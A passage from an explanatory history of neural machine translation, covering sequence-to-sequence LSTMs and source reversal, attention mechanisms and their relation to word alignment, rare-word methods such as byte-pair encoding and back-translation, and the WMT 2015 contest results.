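| Normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Reversing the source sentence leaves the average distance between corresponding words unchanged but brings some pairs much closer together. In a twenty-word sentence, every pair is 20 steps apart in normal order, while after reversal the distances run from 1 to 39. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le believed that the short distances made it easier for training to "establish communication" between the two sentences, though they admitted that they had no complete explanation. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, offers a plausible mechanism in which the model first learns the nearby pairs at the beginning of the sentence, and this helps it gradually learn the distant ones.

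Models trained on reversed source sentences also did much better on long sentences, which distance alone does not easily explain. Reversal increases the distance between corresponding words near the end of the sentence, so the researchers had expected translation to get worse there. They took this result as a sign that the reversed models made better use of their memory, but they did not test this further.

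How well the trick works also depends on the language pair. English and French sentences tend to begin with the same things, and reversal puts these beginnings next to each other. The tutorial warns that the benefit is less certain where word order differs more, and recommends a pair of encoders, one reading in each direction, as somewhat more robust. German would have been a useful test because its verbs often come late in the sentence. The submitted version of the paper apparently included German–English experiments, but the published one covers only English to French.

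### What the network beat

These are the main results on the WMT'14 test set. The LSTMs that translated on their own used a beam of 12.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM system, source in normal order | 26.17 |
| One LSTM system, source reversed | 30.59 |
| Two reversed systems together | 33.27 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five reversed systems together | 34.81 |
| Baseline's candidates, rescored by one normal-order system | 35.61 |
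| Baseline's candidates, rescored by one reversed system | 35.85 |
| Baseline's candidates, rescored by five reversed systems | 36.5 |
| Best WMT'14 system | 37.0 |

A single network scored 2.7 points below the baseline, but an ensemble of five networks, which averaged their predictions for each word, beat it. The networks had the same design and training data but started from different random weights and processed the data in different orders, so they made different mistakes. Suppose each network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.4, and each gives 0.5 to a different wrong word. Any one network would choose wrongly, but averaging the five predictions leaves the correct word at 0.4 and each wrong word at only about 0.1.

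This ensemble required training the whole network five times, and an ensemble of two only matched the baseline. Having several networks mattered more than a wide beam, since the five scored 33.00 with a beam of 1 and 34.50 with a beam of 2.

The baseline was not strong either. Cho and colleagues, who used the same one, described it as Moses with default settings. The best WMT'14 system, a phrase-based one from Edinburgh, scored 2.2 points higher than the five LSTMs. So in 2014 a group of neural networks beat an ordinary phrase-based system but lost to a well-tuned one. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le reported this correctly, but *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) described their score of 34.81 as matching the best published non-neural results. Lecture slides from ÚFAL, the computational linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, correctly list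 the "vanilla" and "tuned" phrase-based systems in separate rows. They also credit Sutskever, Vinyals and Le's paper with convincing researchers that neural translation was the right approach.

There were good reasons to find the system convincing even though it came second. It was a first attempt with little tuning, competing with a method that had been refined for a decade. Unlike the phrase-based system, the network could output only 80,000 French words and replaced all others with a symbol for "unknown", which always counts as an error in BLEU. In a test sentence about Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, it got his first name right but replaced his surname with the symbol. In 2015, a follow-up system from the same laboratory handled rare words and reached a BLEU score of 37.5.

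### Rescoring the baseline's candidates

The networks scored higher when reranking the phrase-based baseline's translations than when translating on their own. For each test sentence, the baseline supplied its 1,000 best candidates, and the LSTM computed the log probability of each one. The system then ranked the candidates by an equally weighted average of that log probability and the baseline's own score. Reranking with five networks raised the baseline's BLEU score from 33.30 to 36.5.

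Even the normal-order LSTM, which scored only 26.17 as a translator, raised the baseline's score to 35.61 when used to rescore its candidates. Reversing the source sentences added more than four points in translation but only 0.24 in rescoring. The candidates probably made up for many of the network's weaknesses, because they already contained the rare names it couldn't produce and followed the source fairly closely. The lists also contained much better translations than the ones the LSTM selected, since using the reference to choose the best candidate for each sentence would have scored about 45.

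It is less clear how much of the gain came from translation. An LSTM without access to the English sentence could still pick out the candidates that were better French. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer asked for a comparison with such a model and noted that in past research it might have helped just as much. The authors agreed that the comparison was necessary, but it does not appear in the published tables. The direct translations don't have this problem, since no language model could score 30 without access to the source.

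### From 16 points to 35 during peer review

The reviewers had seen a much weaker version, which scored 16.2 BLEU on direct translation. One reviewer called the experimental results unconvincing, and another doubted that the idea could ever be practical, arguing that it would not scale to long sentences.

In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the authors explained that they had mistakenly trained on less than a quarter of the available data. They had since corrected this, doubled the vocabulary and cut the batch size (the number of sentences used for each weight update) to an eighth. Six networks together scored 30.77. Because the changes were made together, the figures do not show how much each contributed, but correcting the data error probably accounted for a large part of the improvement.

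The published ensemble had one fewer network and scored four points higher. The reply does not mention reversal and acknowledges that the model could not easily handle long sentences, whereas in the published paper performance drops only slightly, and only on the longest sentences. Reversal was therefore probably discovered between the reply and publication.

The reply also claimed a record. The system had reached 36.1 BLEU with rescoring, and the contest's website listed the best WMT'14 system, Edinburgh's, at 35.8. But the website calculated BLEU differently. When Sutskever, Vinyals and Le scored Edinburgh's output with the program they had used for their own, it got 37.0, and the published paper claims only to be close to the best result.

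### Earlier encoder–decoders

The idea of encoding a sentence as a single vector and decoding a translation from it was more than twenty years old by 2014. In 1991 Lonnie Chrisman used it to translate simple sentences between English and Spanish. He linked two of Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memories, networks that encode a sequence into a fixed-size vector one item at a time and can decode it again, so that a sentence and its translation shared a vector. In 1997 Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco simplified this to a network that encoded the input string as a vector and decoded that vector directly into the output string. Their network had the same basic design as the 2014 models, but it lacked gated units, a large collection of parallel text and computers fast enough to learn from one. Both projects were limited to small, simple tasks.

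Sutskever, Vinyals and Le cited neither. They credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom (2013) as the first to map a whole sentence to a vector and back. This had been done 22 years earlier, though Kalchbrenner and Blunsom may well have been the first to do it with realistic data. Their encoder was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words into progressively larger groups. Sutskever and his co-authors objected that this loses word order, but Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had reported that their model was remarkably sensitive to it. A clearer difference is that Kalchbrenner and Blunsom used their model to rescore a phrase-based system's candidate translations, not to translate by itself.

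Cho and colleagues came closest in June 2014, with a network that had a recurrent encoder, a recurrent decoder and gated units. They noted that it could generate translations, but they trained it on pairs from a phrase table, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words in each language, and used it only to add one more score to each pair. They considered replacing the phrase table with the network but decided that generating the phrases would take too much computation. The extra score raised the baseline's BLEU from 33.30 to 33.87. The 34.54 that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le quoted for this work also includes the effect of a separate neural language model.

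The two groups probably arrived at the idea independently. The Google group told the NeurIPS reviewers that they had been unaware of the Montreal paper, which came out only a few days before the submission deadline. They could hardly have built such a large system in that time.

In December 2023, after winning an award for his work on word vectors, Tomáš Mikolov wrote on Facebook that he had thought of sequence-to-sequence translation before he joined Google Brain. He had planned to train a neural language model on sentences followed by their translations, then give it a sentence and have it generate the translation. He said that he had discussed this with Sutskever and Le, and that they "forgot to mention" him in their paper's acknowledgements.

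Mikolov's name is indeed missing there, although the reference list includes his thesis and his 2010 paper on recurrent language models. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le described their decoder as essentially such a language model, conditioned on the source sentence. Richard Socher, whose work on word vectors Mikolov had criticised in the same post, replied that many of these ideas had been "in the air", and that people often mention an idea without carrying it out at scale. Socher had no part in the translation paper, so his reply does not settle what Mikolov told Sutskever, Vinyals and Le. If the conversations happened as Mikolov described, an acknowledgement would have been fair. But Chrisman, and then Forcada and Ñeco, had published the idea long before any of them. The 2014 paper's new contribution was to show that it worked on 12 million sentence pairs.

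### Will training find the solution?

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le opened their paper with a general argument that supervised training works whenever the labelled examples contain enough information to specify a large network's weights. So if some setting of the weights solves a task, they wrote, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". One reason to think such a setting exists is that people can do the task very rapidly.

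Sutskever explained in interviews why speed matters. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode, he said that a neuron fires only about ten times in 100 milliseconds, and that people can recognise an object in that time. The brain must therefore do it in about ten steps, each with many neurons working in parallel, so a ten-layer network should be able to do the same. He gave a shorter version in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, a 2015 profile in MIT Technology Review. In an interview with David Beyer that year, he concluded that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed".

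The comparison between neurons is the most obvious weak point. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it simplistic to treat artificial and biological neurons as computationally equivalent. Evidence for this objection comes from 2021, when David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. On that estimate, ten steps in the brain might correspond to fifty or more layers. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that some trainable network be large enough, and that network need not have ten layers.

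A bigger problem for the 2014 paper is that people take longer than a tenth of a second to translate a sentence. Even simultaneous interpreters usually follow a few seconds behind the speaker. The LSTM also goes through about forty steps, each depending on the one before, to translate a twenty-word sentence into twenty words, so it was not a ten-layer computation. The speed argument therefore gave no assurance that a suitable network existed, and the researchers had to build one to find out.

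Another condition was that the data must contain enough information to specify the weights. The training set had 348 million French words to predict and the network had 384 million weights, so the data could hardly have determined them all. The ensemble gives more direct evidence of this. If the examples had singled out one solution, all five networks would have made the same predictions and averaging them would have gained nothing, but averaging gained more than four BLEU points. Training found five different, imperfect solutions that were good enough to be useful, so the condition was stricter than necessary.

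The paper's experiments count against the remaining claim, that training will find a good setting if one exists. Reversing the source sentences doesn't change the information they contain, yet it raised the score by 4.7 BLEU points. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the normal-order task needs a larger network. The researchers also failed to train a standard recurrent network on the normal-order task, although they thought it could work in principle because the network receives all the relevant information. They told the NeurIPS reviewers that more tuning might have helped, whereas the LSTM had worked on the first try. They suspected that a standard network would learn from reversed sentences, but did not test this.

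Taken literally, the claim is false. One counterexample is the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of the bits in a 30-bit string contains an odd number of ones. A small network can represent this rule, and elementary algebra can recover the subset from a few dozen examples. But the gradients are almost the same whichever subset is correct, so they give training almost no information about which one it is. When Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks on this task in 2017, the networks did no better than chance at about 30 bits. "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" also opens with an example that leaves learning unaddressed. It cites a proof that two hidden layers are enough to sort N numbers of N bits each, which establishes that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

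A weaker version of the argument fits the evidence better. For many tasks that people perform well, a large network with a suitable design will learn a good solution from enough examples. The design matters, since the LSTM's memory cell and the reversed input were both meant to make a good solution easier to find. However, this version gives no way to tell in advance which tasks a network will learn, which the original argument was supposed to provide.

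### Sutskever's verdict in 2024

In November 2024, NeurIPS gave the paper one of its two Test of Time awards (NeurIPS, 2024). In a talk in Vancouver the following month, Sutskever showed slides from his original presentation and assessed which of its ideas had held up. He summarized the work as an autoregressive model (one that predicts each word from those before it), a large network and a large dataset. He said the model was not the first autoregressive network, but he thought it was the first whose makers really believed that training it well enough would give them whatever they wanted.

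He was less attached to the engineering. A newer design, the transformer, later replaced the LSTM, and he said that putting each layer on its own GPU had not been wise.

One of the old slides included the claim that a ten-layer network could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. The chapter list of a recording, *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver 15122024*, labels this part "The Deep Learning Hypothesis". Sutskever repeated the reasoning about slow neurons, but he assumed only that artificial and biological neurons are not too different, a milder view than the one his critic attributed to him. He explained that he had used the number ten because researchers knew how to train networks of that depth at the time.

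On the final slide of his 2014 talk, Sutskever had claimed that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. A decade later, he thought that this claim, read charitably, had proved correct. But he also said that "pre-training as we know it will end," referring to training on ever larger collections of general text. His reason was that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to collect the text from.

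## Attention and the problem of long sentences

An encoder–decoder has to fit every sentence, long or short, into a vector of the same size. Google's LSTM system used 8,000 numbers for this. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) reported that a smaller network from Montreal, which used 1,000, translated much worse as sentences got longer. They trained the network on English–French sentence pairs of up to 30 words, and it scored 13.92 BLEU on the WMT'14 test set, against 33.30 for the phrase-based system Moses. Moses's own scores tended to rise with sentence length. The gap narrowed on sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, where the network scored 27.03 and Moses 35.40.

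One sample sentence was about balancing "adequate access" to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses within 1,000 feet of a school. The network translated it into French as a sentence about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

The obvious explanation was that 1,000 numbers cannot hold all of a long, complicated sentence. Cho and colleagues also suspected the decoder, because a very different encoder, which merged neighbouring words step by step, failed on long sentences too. That result doesn't settle whether the vector or the decoder was at fault, since both encoders still had to pass the decoder a single vector.

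In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues from the same group cut long sentences into pieces that the network could translate with high confidence, then joined the translations in the original order. This raised the score from 13.92 to 20.86, while random cuts raised it to 16.60. However, the method cannot move a clause to another part of the sentence, and because it translates each piece separately, it cannot use the rest of the sentence to choose words.

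### A new vector for every output word

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) replaced the encoder's single vector with one vector for each source word. Before each output word, the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors. This weighting is called attention.

The encoder consists of two recurrent networks of gated recurrent units, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. For each source word j, the encoder joins the two networks' hidden states into a vector hⱼ of 2,000 numbers, called an annotation. It reflects the words on both sides of word j, but mostly the nearest ones, because recurrent networks represent recent input best. The representation now grows with the sentence, from 10,000 numbers for five words to 100,000 for fifty.

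To produce output word i, the decoder first gives each source position a score:

eᵢⱼ = u · tanh(P sᵢ₋₁ + Q hⱼ).

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state before the new word, and u, P and Q are trained weights. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores for the m source words into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / (exp(eᵢ₁) + … + exp(eᵢₘ)).

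The weighted average of the annotations is the context vector:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₘhₘ.

The decoder computes its new state from the old state, the previous output word and cᵢ, and uses the result to give each French word a probability.

In the earlier example, "she is tired", the decoder has produced "elle est" and has to produce the third word next. The scores and annotations below are invented, and each annotation has two numbers instead of 2,000.

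| Source word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Annotation | Weight × annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (4, 0) | (0.46, 0) |
| is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (1, 1) | (0.04, 0.04) |
| tired | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0, 5) | (0, 4.22) |
| Total | | 23.80 | 1 | | (0.50, 4.26) |

The context vector (0.50, 4.26) comes mostly from "tired", but it also includes a little of "she", which is useful because the French adjective has to be feminine. For the first word, "elle", the scores might have been 4, 1 and 0. With the same annotations, the context vector would then be (3.79, 0.13), almost all of it from "she".

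The network learns which words correspond without labelled alignments. Because the attention weights change smoothly with the scores, the gradient of the ordinary translation loss passes through them and trains the scoring function along with the rest of the network. This would not work if the decoder had to pick a single source word. Luong, Pham and Manning point out in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) that such "hard" attention, which other researchers had used for image captions, needs more complicated training methods such as reinforcement learning. By averaging over the source words instead, Bahdanau and colleagues could keep using maximum-likelihood training.

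Alex Graves's handwriting network of 2013 had already used a similar weighting to keep track of which letters to write next. Its weighting could only move forwards through the text, whereas a translator sometimes has to go back, for example to turn "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne".

### The experiment

Bahdanau and colleagues used the same 348 million words of WMT'14 data as the earlier systems, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language. They trained one network with attention and one without on sentences of up to 30 words, and another such pair on sentences of up to 50. Each of these four networks trained for about five days. A fifth trained for more than ten days, until it stopped improving.

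| System | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

A network with attention trained only on short sentences outperformed one without attention trained on longer sentences. The networks with attention did this with fewer passes through the training data, because they were slower to train. Of the two networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention made 2.2 passes in five days, while the other made 4.5.

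Attention helped most on long sentences. Without it, translation quality dropped steeply as sentences got longer, while the network with attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. One test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly, but the one without it went wrong at the end, writing "en fonction de son état de santé" ("based on his state of health").

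The best network trailed Moses by almost five points on the full test set, mainly because of its limited vocabulary. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, calculated that the 30,000 most common French words cover 94.6% of the words in the test set. If the missing words were scattered at random, about a fifth of all four-word sequences in the reference would contain at least one (1 − 0.946⁴ = 0.20), and the network could never match those sequences. Rare English words also caused trouble, because the encoder received the same "unknown" symbol for all of them. Moses had no such limit, and its language model was also trained on another 418 million words of text.

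On sentences without unknown words, the network scored half a point more than Moses. This comparison favours the network, since it leaves out the sentences that its vocabulary could not handle, and the rest are probably shorter and simpler than average. Jean and colleagues provided better evidence. They trained Bahdanau's network further, which raised its score on the full test set to 29.97. They then replaced each unknown symbol in the output with either a copy of the source word that had the highest attention weight or a dictionary translation of that word. The score rose to 33.08, almost level with Moses, so the vocabulary seems to account for most of the gap.

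### Attention or reversal?

Reversing the source sentence had also helped with long sentences, and it required no change to the network. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le suspected that reversal would have helped the Montreal group as much as cutting sentences into pieces did. A single LSTM network trained on reversed sentences scored 30.59, more than Bahdanau's best. But it had four layers and could output 80,000 French words, so comparing the two scores doesn't settle which remedy is better. The result does show that a fixed vector can still be useful for long sentences if it is large enough and the network is easy to train.

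Reversing the source sentence only changes how many steps separate corresponding words. With attention, the error from any output word reaches every source annotation through the weighted average, without passing through all the steps in between.

Bahdanau's experiment does not completely separate the two effects. The decoder's initial state came from the encoder network that read the sentence right to left, while the network without attention read it only left to right. So part of the gain in the table may come from reversal or from the second encoder network.

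Luong and colleagues ran a cleaner test by starting with a single-encoder, four-layer LSTM system for English-to-German translation and adding one change at a time.

| English–German system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Basic LSTM encoder–decoder | 11.3 |
| Source reversed | 12.6 |
| Dropout added | 14.0 |
| Attention added | 16.8 |
| Input feeding added | 18.1 |
| Local attention instead of global | 19.0 |

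Reversal added 1.3 points and attention added a further 2.8, so attention does something that reversal doesn't. The systems with attention also translated long sentences better and made fewer mistakes with names. Given a sentence about Orlando Bloom and Miranda Kerr, the system without attention wrote "Orlando Bloom und Lucas Miranda". "Lucas Miranda" is a plausible name, but it does not appear in the source.

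Attention only partly solved the problem of length. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared an English–Spanish attention system with a phrase-based one, measuring sentence length in subword units, pieces of words that the network treats as single symbols. The neural system was better overall, but the phrase-based one did better on sentences of 60 units or more. Beyond 80 units the neural translations were much worse, mainly because they were too short.

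### Simpler ways to score

Bahdanau's scoring function is a small neural network that has to run once for every pair of source and output words, or 400 times for a twenty-word sentence with a twenty-word translation. Luong and colleagues tried simpler functions of the decoder's current state and the encoder's state at a source word.

| Name | Score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Dot | s · h | 18.6 |
| General | s · (P h) | 17.3 |
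| Location | one score per position, computed from s alone | 18.1 |

The dot product scored highest of the three, although it has no weights of its own. The encoder and decoder have to learn states that give a large product when a source word is relevant. The researchers' version of Bahdanau's function did poorly, but they had simplified it and thought the simplification might be the reason, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

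It is more surprising that the location function worked at all, because it sets the weights without comparing the decoder's state with any source word. It must rely on the decoder's progress through the sentence to learn where to place attention. It also produced the gain of 2.8 points. The differences between the functions are small, though, and Luong and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test every combination.

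"Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation" (2015) describes local attention, in which the decoder predicts a source position p and considers only words within ten places of it. The decoder multiplies the weight of the word at position j by exp(−(j − p)²/50), so a word five places from p keeps 61% of its weight and a word ten places away keeps 14%. The best single system combined local attention with the general scoring function and reached 19.0 BLEU.

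Unlike a phrase-based decoder, an attention decoder keeps no record of the source words it has translated, so it may translate a word twice or skip it. Luong and colleagues addressed this with input feeding. At each step, their decoder combines the context with its own state in a single vector, which it also receives as input at the next step so that later attention weights can take earlier ones into account.

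### Are attention weights word alignments?

Bahdanau and colleagues described their network as learning to align, and their plots of the weights support this, though they showed only four sentences. Most of the weight lay near the diagonal, as expected for English and French, and it moved backwards through "European Economic Area" because French reverses the order of those words. For "the man", the decoder drew on both English words when it produced "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

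Luong and colleagues tested the idea on 508 German–English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. They linked each output word to the source word with the highest weight and measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement with the human links and 1 for none. Their single systems scored between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a program built for the task. The replacement of unknown words is further evidence for the idea, since it could not have gained three BLEU points if the weights had usually picked the wrong word.

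Attention weights matched word alignments much less closely in some other systems. Koehn and Knowles checked how often the highest weight fell on the word chosen by an ordinary alignment program. It did so for 72% to 78% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In the German–English example they printed, every link appeared to be off by one position, though the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation. One possibility is that an annotation also contains information about neighbouring words, so the decoder can get what it needs from an adjacent position.

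In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether mismatches between attention and human word alignments are mistakes. In their German–English system, only 54% of the attention weight fell on the words that human annotators had linked. The figure was 68% for nouns and 49% for verbs, yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, which help determine the right verb and its form. A decoder that followed the human alignment more closely might well translate verbs worse.

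The Transformer, a later design built around attention, departs from alignment in another way. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that for many output words the network puts most of the attention weight on the final full stop or the end-of-sentence symbol. The vectors that attention takes from these positions are close to zero, so weight placed there adds almost nothing to the average. This reduces the influence of the source when the words the network has already produced are a better guide, for instance when it has to produce "gentlemen" after "ladies and". These links are wrong as alignments, but they show how the network balances the source sentence against its own earlier output.

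Training can also improve alignment without changing translation quality. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019) trained one of a Transformer's attention heads (sets of attention weights) to match word alignments. The alignments improved and the translations stayed equally good. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) left the translation network unchanged and added a separate component that extracts alignments from its internal vectors. These alignments were better than those from GIZA++, a standard alignment program from the statistical era. The network evidently had more information about which words correspond than its attention weights showed.

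Researchers still use attention for alignment, but more selectively. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, takes its alignments from only eight of a language model's attention heads for each language pair. Most heads carry no useful signal, so its developers chose the eight by testing every head against known word alignments.

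## The translation contests of 2015 and 2016

At the end of 2014, neural networks could match an ordinary phrase-based system at English–French translation, but the best phrase-based system was still ahead. Rare words accounted for much of the gap. Over the next year, researchers found several ways around the networks' limited vocabulary and a way to learn from untranslated text. They also entered their networks in public contests, where human judges compared them with phrase-based systems.

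### Copying unknown words

The "unknown" symbols in the output of Google's LSTM system did not show which English words they stood for. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) trained the network to supply this information. An alignment program first matched the words in each pair of training sentences. The researchers then replaced each unknown French word with a symbol giving the position of its English counterpart relative to its own, up to seven places to the left or right.

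For example, "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" is "Le portique écotaxe de Pont-de-Buis" in French. If the French vocabulary lacks "portique", "écotaxe" and "Pont-de-Buis", a symbol replaces each word and shows where to find its English counterpart. "Portique" is the second French word and "portico" is the third English word, so "portique" becomes "unknown, one place to the right". "Écotaxe" becomes "unknown, one place to the left", and "Pont-de-Buis" becomes "unknown, same place". When the trained network outputs one of these symbols, a separate program finds the English word and looks it up in a dictionary built from the alignments. If the dictionary has no entry, the program copies the English word unchanged, which is usually right for a name.

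This added 2.8 BLEU points to an ensemble of eight LSTMs with a 40,000-word French vocabulary. A second ensemble, with 80,000 words and three times as much training text, scored 37.5, against 37.0 for Edinburgh's phrase-based system, the best at WMT'14. Under the contest's own scoring program, the scores were 36.6 and 35.8. The ensemble was the first neural system to beat the best result on a WMT'14 task, but the margin was small and required eight large networks. The phrase-based system still did slightly better on the sentences with the most rare words.

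### Larger vocabularies

In Montreal, Jean and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary to 500,000 words. This was difficult because the softmax function requires a score for every word. To make it practical, they divided the training text into portions, each with a limit of 15,000 to 50,000 different target words, and the network scored only the words in the current portion. When translating, it scored the 30,000 most common words plus up to ten likely translations of each source word, taken from a dictionary. On an ordinary processor, this reduced the time per output word from 0.80 seconds to 0.12.

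Once both networks had replaced their unknown words, the larger vocabulary gained a point on English–French but nothing on English–German, where it scored 18.89 and the 50,000-word vocabulary scored 18.97. German should have benefited more than French, because it forms compounds freely. The 50,000 most common German words cover only 90.4% of the test text, while 500,000 cover 96.1%. An ensemble of eight large-vocabulary networks reached 21.59 on English–German, above the previous best of 20.67, but no single network came close to that figure.

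### Building words from pieces

Even a vocabulary of 500,000 words leaves out many names and most new compounds. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, started from the observation that people can often translate a word they have never seen. For example, anyone who knows the German for "sewage", "treatment" and "plant" can easily translate "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant). Of 100 rare German words that the three Edinburgh researchers examined, 56 were compounds and 21 were names.

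They split words with byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage had published in 1994 as a way to compress files. The program starts with single letters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Suppose the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word.

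| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "newest" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | n e w e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· |

Before the first merge, three pairs each occur nine times, and the program merges the one it found first. The next two merges create "lo" and "low". The word "lowest" does not occur in the text, but the program can now split it into "low" and "est·", both of which the network has seen. For English and German, the researchers ran 89,500 merges on the two languages together, so that a name would be split the same way in both. Common words become single symbols and rare words become several, and only an unfamiliar character can still produce an unknown symbol.

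The gains in BLEU were modest. On English–German, an ensemble using byte-pair encoding scored 24.7, against 24.2 for one that looked up unknown words in a dictionary. The paper's largest improvement for this language pair, 1.1 points, came from cutting rare words into two-letter pieces instead. On a 100-point measure of accuracy for rare words, byte-pair encoding raised the score from 36.8 to 41.8, but on words that never occurred in training it lowered the score from 36.8 to 33.6. A syntax-based statistical system did better than all the networks on both groups of words. The stronger argument for byte-pair encoding was its simplicity, since the network could translate any word without a dictionary or a separate replacement step.

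### Learning from untranslated text

Another advantage of phrase-based systems was that their language models learned from untranslated text, while neural networks learned only from sentence pairs. For English–German, WMT supplied 4.2 million pairs, compared with 160 million sentences of untranslated German. Researchers had attached a separately trained language model to a German–English network, but its score rose only from 23.6 to 24.0.

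Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, turned the German text into sentence pairs instead. They trained a German–English network, used it to translate 3.6 million German sentences into English, and added the resulting pairs to the training data of their English–German network, a method they called back-translation. The English half of each new pair contains the first network's mistakes, but people wrote the German half, which the second network learns to produce.

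On the 2015 test set, back-translation raised the BLEU score of a single English–German network from 22.8 to 25.7. It raised a German–English one from 26.7 to 30.4, above the phrase-based system's 29.3. Pairing the extra German sentences with an empty source instead of a back-translation gained only 0.4 points, and with too many of these pairs the network learned to ignore the source.

The quality of the back-translations had little effect on the final scores. Sennrich and colleagues produced them with three systems that scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3, and the resulting English–German ensembles scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6, compared with 23.6 without back-translation. Back-translation also helped without new text. On Turkish–English, back-translating the English half of the existing pairs gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.7 for new text. The extra variety in the source sentences probably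 keeps the network from memorising its training data.

Phrase-based systems kept some of their advantage even after back-translation was introduced. Burlot and Yvon (2019) confirmed in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* that the method was very effective, but noted that it used only part of the available text, whereas a phrase-based language model could learn from billions of sentences.

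### How WMT ranked its entries

At WMT, the judges were researchers from the participating teams. Each judge saw a source sentence, a human translation and up to five anonymous system outputs in random order, and ranked the outputs from best to worst. The organisers split these rankings into pairwise comparisons and calculated a score for each system. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a range of likely ranks for each, and counted systems with overlapping ranges as tied.

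Individual judgments were unreliable. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) reported in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that agreement between judges averaged 0.36 that year, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the year's 569,287 comparisons were enough to separate most systems. Under this procedure, specialists in phrase-based translation judged neural output without knowing it was neural.

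### 2015: Montreal and Stanford

In 2015, WMT received 68 entries from 24 institutions, according to *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015). Only the five from Montreal were purely neural. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of these five entries. The BLEU ranks cover only systems trained on the contest's own data, while the human ranks also include online services.

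| Direction | BLEU | Rank by BLEU | Rank by human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 24.8 | 1 of 11 | 1–2 of 16 |
| English–Czech | 18.3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Czech–English | 23.3 | 3 of 6 | 3–4 of 7 |
| German–English | 27.6 | 6 of 9 | 6–7 of 13 |
| Finnish–English | 13.6 | 7 of 9 | 10 of 14 |

On English–German, Montreal tied for first place with a syntax-based system from Edinburgh, although Montreal's network had trained only on the previous year's data. On English–Czech, Montreal had the highest BLEU score, but the judges preferred three other systems, including a phrase-based one from Edinburgh and Johns Hopkins University. In this case, BLEU overstated the quality of neural output.

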